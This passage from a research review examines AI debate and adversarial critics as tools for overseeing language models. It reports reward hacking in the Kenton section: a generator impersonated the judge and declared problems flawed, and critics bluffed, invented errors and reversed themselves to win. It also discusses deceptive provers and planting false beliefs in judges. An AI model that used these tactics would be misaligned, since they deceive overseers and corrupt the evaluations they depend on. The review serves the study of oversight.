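| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People who instead spoke with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

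The human result is encouraging but less decisive than the paper's title suggests. The debate group began below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and guessed again would also have improved on average. The percentages imply that each of these two groups had fewer than 100 people, too few to reliably distinguish the debate group's final 57.6% from guessing or from the consultancy group's 48.8%. A separate group, which read debates before discussing them, also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but that change was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

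The AI judges had much less room to improve. They probably knew many of the facts from their training, and Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points. Their results can't show that people make better use of arguments in general, but they show that a debate can lead a model to abandon correct answers, since Gemma's accuracy fell from well above chance to about chance.

#### Planting false beliefs in AI judges

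Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to adopt a true or false general belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was true. This judge moved further towards its assigned belief, whereas in the calculation above, good evidence moves every judge towards the truth.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs, by contrast, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, so some models can partly correct such a belief. Judges had instructions both to keep to an assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Some of the difference between models may come from how they handled that conflict rather than how well they weighed evidence.

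*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a more consistent advantage for debate, using claims about Covid and climate. Consultants who argued for the truth raised the accuracy of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges, but those who argued for a falsehood lowered it sharply. Debate produced smaller gains and smaller losses, especially for the weaker Qwen judge. If a builder can't tell in advance when the generator is wrong, smaller losses may matter more than a higher average.

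Adding more copies of the same judge is unlikely to remove a shared belief. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, increasing AI panels from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, though those judges also had different personas, which may have contributed.

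*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing on cases where the judge's first opinion is wrong, and checking whether more time or compute helps in those cases. For a critique loop, this means recording the judge's verdict before it sees the critique, then reporting separately how many wrong verdicts the critique corrected and how many right ones it overturned. Average accuracy would not distinguish a critic that corrects ten verdicts and overturns ten right ones from a critic that changes none, though only the first has been shown to influence the judge.

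## Training generator and critic against each other before a judge

In the tests described so far, critics were not rewarded for misleading the judge. Rewarding a critic for winning encourages objections that fool the judge, just as rewarding the generator for winning encourages wrong answers that fool it. There are theoretical reasons to expect true answers to win anyway, but results from the 2026 training experiments differ on how much an adversarial critic helps.

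### Why training to win might favour true answers

Training favours right answers as long as Youden's J, the average extra reward for a right answer, stays above zero. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, as Irving and colleagues hoped, J should stay above zero even when both debaters argue as well as they can. Both would then tell the truth as convincingly as possible at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

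One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose the generator claims 78,500. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. The generator has to state how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong, and the critic points to it. The generator then splits that half, and the process repeats until one number remains, after about 20 splits. The judge tests that number to see whether the generator or the critic is wrong.

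Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge that can do only a modest amount of computation could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the critic must be able to count the primes itself to know which half contains the false count.

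### Arguments too tangled to refute

A dishonest generator can exploit a critic's limited ability to find errors. In 2020, *Debate update* by Barnes and Christiano reported that people playing the dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. At least one of these claims is false, but the critic would have to factor the number to know which, so it can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

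Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since factoring is famously hard. But they found that the same tactic worked on all the physics questions they had been studying. The debater picks a subclaim that would support the answer. The subclaim is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support the answer.

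Honest arguments can look just as fragile. In some of them, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the honest side. If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, and each is independently right 99% of the time, the argument holds only 37% of the time. Experts often avoid long arguments by relying on intuitions built from many cases, but they can't easily show a judge why those intuitions are reliable.

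Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if checking its steps at random would have a fair chance of exposing a flaw. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a random check finds it in about one debate in 1,000, which provides very little training signal.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by giving the critic an easier task. The generator, called the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to name the false one. The generator then picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

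In the last round, the generator's reward is

$$s\,(z-p)$$

where $p$ is the critic's probability and $z$ is 1 if a human judges the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The sign $s$ is +1 if the generator called the probability too low and −1 if it called it too high. Earlier rounds use a similar reward, but compare $p$ with what the critic's next set of estimates implies. The critic receives the opposite reward.

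Suppose the generator divides the possible factors of a large number into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor, when exactly one does. The critic gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the generator can't tell which claim is false either, then picking one and calling 0.9 too low earns, on average,

$$0.9(1-0.9)+0.1(0-0.9)=0$$

Calling it too high also earns zero. The critic can still reject the overall claim by stating that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, without knowing which, so the tangled argument no longer earns a reward.

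However, the critic can treat a correct argument the same way. If all ten subclaims are true and all are needed, the critic can still give each a probability of 0.9 and say that one must be false. The honest generator can correct any single estimate by only 0.1. The protocol therefore works for honest generators only when their arguments are stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

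An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a $\rho$ of 10. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a generator can expect a positive reward, whatever the critic does, if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly. They also prove that if the generator's answers are often wrong, some critic can keep the generator's average reward low, even when the generator's arguments are unstable. A later revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

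The second result has practical limitations. The critic's computation is a multiple of the generator's, and for $q$ subclaims the bound on that multiple includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. The proof also builds the critic by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable critic exists but not that training will find one. In an online discussion of the protocol, one researcher objected that the hard part had always been recognising sound arguments that resemble tangled ones, and that rejecting both leaves that problem unsolved.

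*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the generator loses, or choose a subclaim to examine. If the generator falsely claims that two thirds of the papers on a subject support it, the critic can pick one of those papers at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim. If the generator relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the majority, so the critic objects that the argument is too sensitive.

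With $\rho$ at 4 and five levels of argument, the critic reaches a false claim in at least one debate in 1,024. Searching every branch would mean examining $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, claims. Honest play is also the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues say makes training more stable. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the right strategy for the critic depends on the generator's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses human judgements only as answers to individual questions. Correct but delicate arguments, such as long mathematical proofs, therefore need another method, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest computer-checked proofs.

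These guarantees concern the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can reach the correct verdict and still pursue another aim by choosing which true things to say.

### A first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play prover (the generator) and estimator (the critic) on questions about long texts. They trained the critic to give accurate probabilities, trained the generator with GRPO, and used larger models in place of the human judge. Neither side clearly improved, and each of the theory's main assumptions failed.

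| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The critic's probabilities are accurate | Their errors fluctuated without steady improvement |
| The subclaims support the claim above them | They drifted away from it |
| Each side adapts to the other | The generator hardly changed, and its average reward was negative or near zero |
| The final verdicts are reliable | They were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

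In one transcript, the critic gave almost every subclaim a probability near 0.5, even though it could read the text.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how language models learn, but their experiment can't establish this. They updated the generator only once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it 20 updates. These barely changed the generator, so the run can't show where training leads. They also didn't measure tangled arguments, and they say their results don't refute the theory. The practical obstacle they found was that small models couldn't break a claim into relevant parts reliably enough for the game to begin.

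### Debate training with a Gemini model

Kenton and colleagues used a much simpler protocol with much larger models. As described earlier, one model both solves mathematics problems and criticises the solutions, and eight votes by a frozen judge set the two rewards, $r$ and $1-r$. The critic responds only once. The trained model is in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each training batch updates it in both roles. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

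The problems resemble those in the AIME contest. The judge model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

#### Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

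A rising reward can mean that the generator is solving more problems or that it is fooling the judge more often. Kenton and colleagues distinguish these with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

$a$ and $b$ count the right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ count the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the judge working alone accepted 55 of the 60 right answers and 25 of the 40 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.36. With a critic, it accepted 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.62.

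Kenton and colleagues count a fall in MCC during training as reward hacking. This detects a judge that either accepts or rejects too much.

#### Accuracy at its peak and afterwards

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between the judge-only baseline and RLVR:

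$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}=0.45$$

The 45% is a rough estimate based on three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one RLVR run. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

What happened after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. In the baseline, accuracy fell as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The generator had learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The generator also used authoritative language and declared problems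 to be flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the generator's steps instead of checking them.

With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The generator still skipped steps and sometimes called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks. The critic learned to point out steps the generator really had skipped. It also complained about ambiguous wording, such as whether a number had to be real, but these complaints seldom won a majority of the votes.

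Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to write solutions. A baseline trained equally slowly might also have taken longer to collapse. The difference in behaviour is better evidence that the critic helped, because the baseline had come to impersonate the judge almost every time.

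Two other changes meant to help the judge failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of evaluating one, the generator learned to exploit it faster. When the generator had to write short numbered steps, accuracy reached a lower peak and then declined quickly.

#### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They compared the baseline, debate with one critique, and debate in which the generator also rebuts the critique. MCC and accuracy fell least with the rebuttal and most in the baseline. The rebuttal brought the weakened judge's accuracy close to the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone, but it made no difference when the normal judge was used.

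The rebuttals were poorly argued. The critic bluffed, as described earlier, and the generator replied with bold text, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge went back to examining the mathematics. A rebuttal may therefore be worth including when the judge can't check much on its own.

#### Prompts that asked for wrong answers

In another test, the prompt told the generator to give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, and one response included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with the normal prompt. This happened in both the baseline and debate, but the judge was still more reliable with a critic.

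When the generator and critic both had misleading prompts and the judge was weakened, the generator again learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors. This is probably because the generator got more reward for correct solutions than for deliberate mistakes, while the weakened judge still rewarded the critic's invented errors. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a model may drop a prompted instruction more easily than a habit learned in training.

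#### Why the critic had a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and applied a penalty that grew with each extra word. With the 150-word limit, the critic still became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

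They think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the developer restricts it. But a critic limited to 150 words may not have room to explain a subtle error. The critic's task was also harder because the judge ruled on the final answer, and a critic could expose a false step without showing that the answer was wrong. The judge might then have to solve the problem itself, whereas in the prime-counting debate it had only one small fact to check.

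A separate experiment suggests that the judge limits what a critic can learn. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned fairly well when rewarded for correctly classifying a frozen generator's solutions, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or too hard to change, for the critic to earn much reward by recognising right answers.

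### Runs in which the critic learned false objections

Another team trained Qwen3-30B in both roles on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The generator's accuracy rose and finished between a judge-only baseline and RLVR. But in the version with a rebuttal, where the critic spoke last, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

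The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, whatever its quality. Sometimes it first agreed that a solution looked correct, which gave the generator nothing to rebut, and then called it wrong in the final speech. The same problem appeared more slowly when a copy of the Qwen model acted as judge. With that judge, the accuracy curves were too close to rank the methods. These were single runs, and the team had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline's, so the higher accuracy is only weak evidence for debate.

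Training compares answers to the same question, so accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. The table shows how many the judge accepts before and after the critic learns to attack every answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 84% | 43% |
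| MCC | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Average extra reward for a right answer | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The judge is now wrong more often than not, but a right answer still earns more reward than a wrong one, so training still improves the generator. A developer might tolerate this for a while if they only want a better generator, but not if they also need the judge's verdicts, for example to decide which answers to release.

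Speaking last gave this critic an advantage, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also spoke last in their main experiment. Their word limits and stronger judge probably helped. Another difference, they point out, is that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems. The other team had limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think was meant to leave room for improvement. As in the median example, a critic facing mostly correct work can win often only by inventing faults.

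The other team suggests having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so neither has the advantage of speaking last. It also suggests penalizing the critic heavily when the generator identifies an objection as false. That would require a reliable way to check the generator's claim, or the generator would learn to call every objection false.

### Imitating training by selecting the best samples

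Training runs are expensive and hard to repeat, so in 2026 researchers at Arcadia Alignment simulated them by selecting from model outputs. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. After reading each critique, the judge, a smaller Qwen model, estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then simulate a better generator by picking solutions the judge rated as likely to be correct, and a better critic by picking critiques that lowered the judge's estimate.

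Suppose two solutions receive these scores from the judge:

| | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.3 |
| Solution B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.6 |

Solution A has the higher expected score with an ordinary critic, but B does with a critic that always finds the most damaging objection. The stronger critic improves the choice if the third critique of A identifies a real bug, and makes it worse if that critique is a bluff.

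The study used 28 questions from programming, ARC-AGI-1 logic puzzles and formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Without a critic, selecting the answers that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programs but raised it on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding an ordinary critic generally improved accuracy, and on programs and proofs it reduced the harm from selecting for the judge's ratings. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three tasks.

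A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but hurt on proofs. Giving the generator the same number of extra tokens for its own reasoning worked less well than debate on programs and puzzles, but better on proofs.

Selecting critiques had a small effect on average, but the effect varied between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, selecting the more damaging critiques helped because they more often included an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the best critiques didn't include such an input, and selecting them made the result worse.

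The judge may have barely checked one critique that the researchers count as a success. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. The critique used the example of three points in a line, starting from the middle, and stated that the correct answer was 4 and the program's answer was 6. The correct answer is 5, because the first step always reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average. The program was wrong, but the critique's figure for the correct answer was also wrong. After reading this critique, the judge gave the program no chance of being correct, compared with 59% after a critique that found no counterexample.

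A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while keeping only the most damaging critique added little, except on programs when the debate also included a rebuttal. A builder can average scores this way without training a critic.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that an untrained critic provides most of the benefit. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate with frozen critics did no better than the judge-only baseline, and they concluded that training the critic alongside the generator is essential. Their evidence is weaker because they report this result in one sentence, without figures. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

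The most likely explanation is that training can find tricks that selection can't. Suppose an untrained generator impersonates the judge in one solution out of 10,000. A pool of 50 solutions will contain an example only 0.5% of the time, so selection can rarely exploit it. Reinforcement learning samples solutions to many questions over many steps. Once the trick earns a reward, the generator uses it more often across questions, and a frozen critic can't adapt in response.

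Other results fit this explanation. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the generator's gains in reward carried over to new problems better under the judge than under the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific. RLAC's frozen critic also became easier to avoid as its generator trained. If this explanation is right, a frozen critic should help early in training and lose its value later. A developer could check this by plotting the judge's MCC over time.

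The critics' instructions may also matter. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critics to concede. In their standard prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions. A frozen critic with that prompt would also endorse wrong solutions when it missed their faults, so the judge might accept more of them than it would have on its own. Training removed this problem by making the critic concede less often.

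Whether the judge reasons before answering seems less important. Arcadia Alignment's judge normally answered with a single word, whereas Kenton and colleagues' judge reasoned first. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about the programming questions, selecting better critiques still added little.

The result could also be due to chance. Arcadia Alignment used too few questions to detect a small benefit from a stronger critic, and its researchers say their results don't settle whether improving the critic is useful.

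A direct test would repeat Kenton and colleagues' training three times, each with a different critic: a frozen untrained one, a frozen copy of the critic from the end of an earlier run, and one that trains with the generator. All three runs would need the same prompt, word limit and learning rate. If the frozen copy did as well as the critic in training, developers could train a critic once and reuse it, as *Code-A1* nearly achieved with its test writer. If the frozen copy helped at first and then failed, the critic would have to keep learning as long as the generator does.

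## Choosing between a cooperative and an adversarial critic

Researchers call a critic adversarial because its tone is hostile, because it has to argue against the generator's answer, or because it earns its reward when the generator fails. A developer can set the tone and the side it argues in a prompt, without training. The reward matters more because it determines what the critic learns to do, including whether it learns to invent faults.

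These features often occur separately. Kenton and colleagues told their critic to confirm correct solutions, but rewarding it for the generator's losses overrode that instruction. The critic in RLAC (Wu and colleagues) is also rewarded when the generator fails, but a hostile tone would not help it because a validator rules on its objections. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a critic with none of the three features. Its prompt calls the model it checks a "fellow engineer", it is free to agree, and it has no training reward. *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026) also uses untrained critics, but the instructions for one of them call it a "proposal destroyer".

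### What tone and assigned sides change

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) tested the effects of tone and of assigning sides in committees of two or three models. The committees discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Each model chose an answer alone and then replied to the others' arguments. For each reply, Qian told the model to seek common ground or to stress-test the other's position, or gave no instruction about tone.

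Depending on the committee, models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies but only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. Tone had little effect on the answers they chose. A model's last answer matched its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases.

Telling a model to disagree also had little effect on how often the other model changed its answer. In a separate experiment, Qian privately told one model to oppose the message it was answering. All of its replies then expressed disagreement, whereas 52.3% of the corresponding replies in the ordinary debates had expressed strong agreement. The model that received the objection changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates, a difference of about four cases in 300.

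These were opinion questions without right answers, and Qian did not measure whether discussion improved the answers. A model may have kept its answer because it ignored a good argument or because it never received one. Many models also had little reason to change their answers, since they strongly agreed with most arguments even without a tone instruction. Still, the study shows that a builder can't tell from a critic's harsh wording whether its objections have any effect.

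Models usually changed their answers after conceding a point. In one example, a model had not considered how people ordinarily read the survey question until another model explained it. Qian therefore recommends giving models different information or tools instead of relying on differences in how they behave. Consistent with this, OpenAI's code reviewer improved when it could read the whole repository and run code.

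Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, tested how tone affects performance on questions with right answers. They gave each model in a pair one of eight personas, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy, and tried every combination. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst. But the best and worst combinations differed by at most 5.9 percentage points, and some of that difference is chance, because they are the extremes of dozens of combinations.

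Even with the best personas, debate did not always beat a single model. On commonsense questions, debates between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B scored at most 82.1%, while Qwen alone scored 85.5%.

### Telling debaters to win or to help

A prompt can also give a debater a goal. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared three goals, using the same pairs of models and the same judges:

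- In competitive debate, each model defends an assigned verdict and tries to convince the judge.
- In consensus-seeking debate, a form of peer debate, the models revise their views towards agreement.
- In collaborative debate, each model still defends an assigned verdict, but its prompt asks it to supply missing evidence, accept valid points from the other side and name a weakness in its own argument.

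The task was to decide whether an answer from GPT-4 contained an error. The table shows F2 scores, which combine precision and recall but give recall more weight. Each score is an average over three sets of answers and ten runs. The first model in each pair also served as judge in the competitive and collaborative debates.

| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
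|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did much worse than the alternatives. Its debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and the judge missed many errors. The amount of text doesn't explain the gap, since collaborative debates used only about 15% more tokens. Collaborative debate skipped the discussion when both models already agreed, which gave it an advantage. When Chen and colleagues applied the same rule to competitive debate, its scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair of models.

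It is much less clear that collaboration helped. About 62% of GPT-4's answers contained errors, so a program that reported an error every time would have a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 1. Its F2 would be

$$\frac{5 \times 0.62 \times 1}{4 \times 0.62 + 1} = 0.89$$

That is 89 on the table's scale, higher than any score in the table. The results show that competitive prompts led judges to miss errors, but they don't show that collaborative prompts helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones.

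A smaller test on grade-school mathematics used ordinary accuracy, which avoids this problem. With 16 model calls, collaborative debate between two small models scored 90.6% and competitive debate scored 56.4%, while the better of the two models scored 90.8% without debate. Collaborative debate avoided the drop in accuracy that competitive debate caused, but it was no better than having no debate.

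Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that collaborative debate does at least as well as the other two kinds. If debaters gain only from winning, one possible equilibrium is that their messages carry no information and the judge ignores them. The proof assumes this worst case for competitive debate but the best available equilibrium for collaborative debate and the third kind, so the result follows largely from the definitions. It also assumes that collaborative debaters aim to inform the judge, and prompting them to do so doesn't guarantee that they will.

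### Adversarial review of code and documents

Qiu and Gill's system gives three roles to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A programmer writes code, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic checks the list. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the critic considers whether each reported fault is real, but it also looks for faults the reviewer missed. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds, and then the programmer revises the code. This repeats until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that no faults remain.

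The next table compares this design with simpler ones on three tests. For pull requests, F1 measures how well a system's comments match those of human reviewers, and GPT-5.2 judges the matches.

| Design | Programs that pass (105 problems) | F1 of comments (100 pull requests) | GitHub issues resolved (500 issues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
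| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| Three separate reviewers and a fourth that combines their reviews | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic with revised prompts | – | 0.533 | – |

Every design used the same model, so differences in model strength can't explain the results, but the amount of compute varied. On the programming problems, the designs with one or two reviewers allowed a single revision, while the design with a reviewer and a critic allowed several. On the GitHub issues, that design used about 4.5 times as many tokens as working without review. Qiu and Gill did not compare it with using the same number of tokens for several independent attempts, so the gains may come from extra revisions and not from having a critic.

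The original prompts did worst on pull requests. In one case, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. Their revised prompts require the critic to say whether an objection rests on specific code or is only a doubt. The reviewer must correct a comment that the code contradicts, and can settle a doubt only by citing code that confirms or refutes the suspected fault.

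This raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533 without making the critic more hostile. But Qiu and Gill revised the prompts in response to failures on 100 pull requests and then tested them on the same 100, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

A critic can also fail by accepting unnecessary work. One GitHub issue was a request for a new option in a function that writes tables. The reviewer raised the case of a user calling the separate function that reads tables, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. The programmer then made extra changes, and the patch failed its tests. Without review, the model had solved the same issue with a smaller patch.

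Zhou and colleagues tested harsher reviewers on technical documents. DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote each document, and two other models criticised it over two rounds. One acted as a devil's advocate about engineering choices, while the other looked for ways the proposal could crash or lose data. If the writer rejected a suggestion, a model other than the reviewer that had made it settled the dispute. The average score rose from 23.8 to 26.2 out of 50, but the effect depended on the task:

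| Task | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Security audit | +27.6% |
| Writing code | +20.8% |
| Designing a system | +15.6% |
| Reviewing a proposal | −0.8% |
| Analysing requirements | −7.5% |

In the requirements task, the reviewers recommended cutting parts that the document needed, and its completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. When Zhou and colleagues then told one reviewer to look for missing requirements instead, the score still fell, but by less.

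They attribute the gains partly to the adversarial prompts, but they did not test friendlier reviewers on the tasks that improved. The full system also used more models and more rounds than a single draft, and cost seven times as much. The main scores came from the model that had written the documents. Under a second scorer, which had served as a reviewer, the average gain was only 2.7% and not statistically significant. The loss on requirements comes from a single task, run five times, but it is a plausible warning that a critic looking for excess may also cut necessary material.

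### The training comparison that is missing

These comparisons all vary prompts or the arrangement of models. A direct test of the reward would train two copies of the same critic, one to be accurate and one to make the generator lose, while keeping the prompt, generator, judge and compute the same. No published study seems to have done this.

Kim and colleagues trained one critic under three rewards, but all three were cooperative. Polezhaev and colleagues also compared several rewards, all based on whether the agent completed its task. The critic trained by Pulici and colleagues competes with its generators, but its reward depends on an answer key, so it can't gain by misleading anyone.

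When the generator is wrong, a cooperative reward and an adversarial one favour the same behaviour, because a sound objection earns both. They conflict when the generator is right. Suppose that 80% of answers are right, and that the judge upholds 90% of true objections and 20% of false ones. If the critic approves a right answer, the judge still rejects it 5% of the time. A critic that objects only to wrong answers and one that objects to everything would then win these shares of cases:

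$$0.2(0.9)+0.8(0.05)=0.22 \qquad 0.2(0.9)+0.8(0.2)=0.34$$

An adversarial reward therefore favours objecting to everything, even though the judge would then reject four times as many right answers. One possible compromise is to charge the critic a penalty $c$ whenever the judge dismisses an objection. Let $u$ be the probability that the judge upholds a false objection and $e$ the probability that it rejects a right answer that the critic has approved. Inventing a fault stops paying once

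$$c > \frac{u-e}{1-u}$$

In the example, a penalty of 0.19 is enough. If the judge upheld 60% of false objections, the penalty would have to be about 1.4. A penalty that large would also discourage the critic from reporting real faults that the judge is reluctant to accept. A penalty can't make up for a judge that finds true and false objections equally convincing.

### Training a critic against a deceptive generator

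Another compromise is to reward the critic for accuracy and give the adversarial role to a generator. In a prover-verifier game, two generators act as provers. The helpful prover writes solutions meant to be right and convincing, while the deceptive prover writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier acts as critic and judge, and learns from known answers to accept right solutions and reject wrong ones. It can't succeed by rejecting everything, because some of the solutions are right. SPC, which trains a critic on planted errors, prevents this in the same way.

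Prover-verifier games are meant to produce solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) define this to mean that the verifier must accept every correct solution from the helpful prover and reject every possible solution with a wrong answer, however convincing.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). According to Kim and Lee, the resulting prover solved 60% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

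#### Separating solving from explaining

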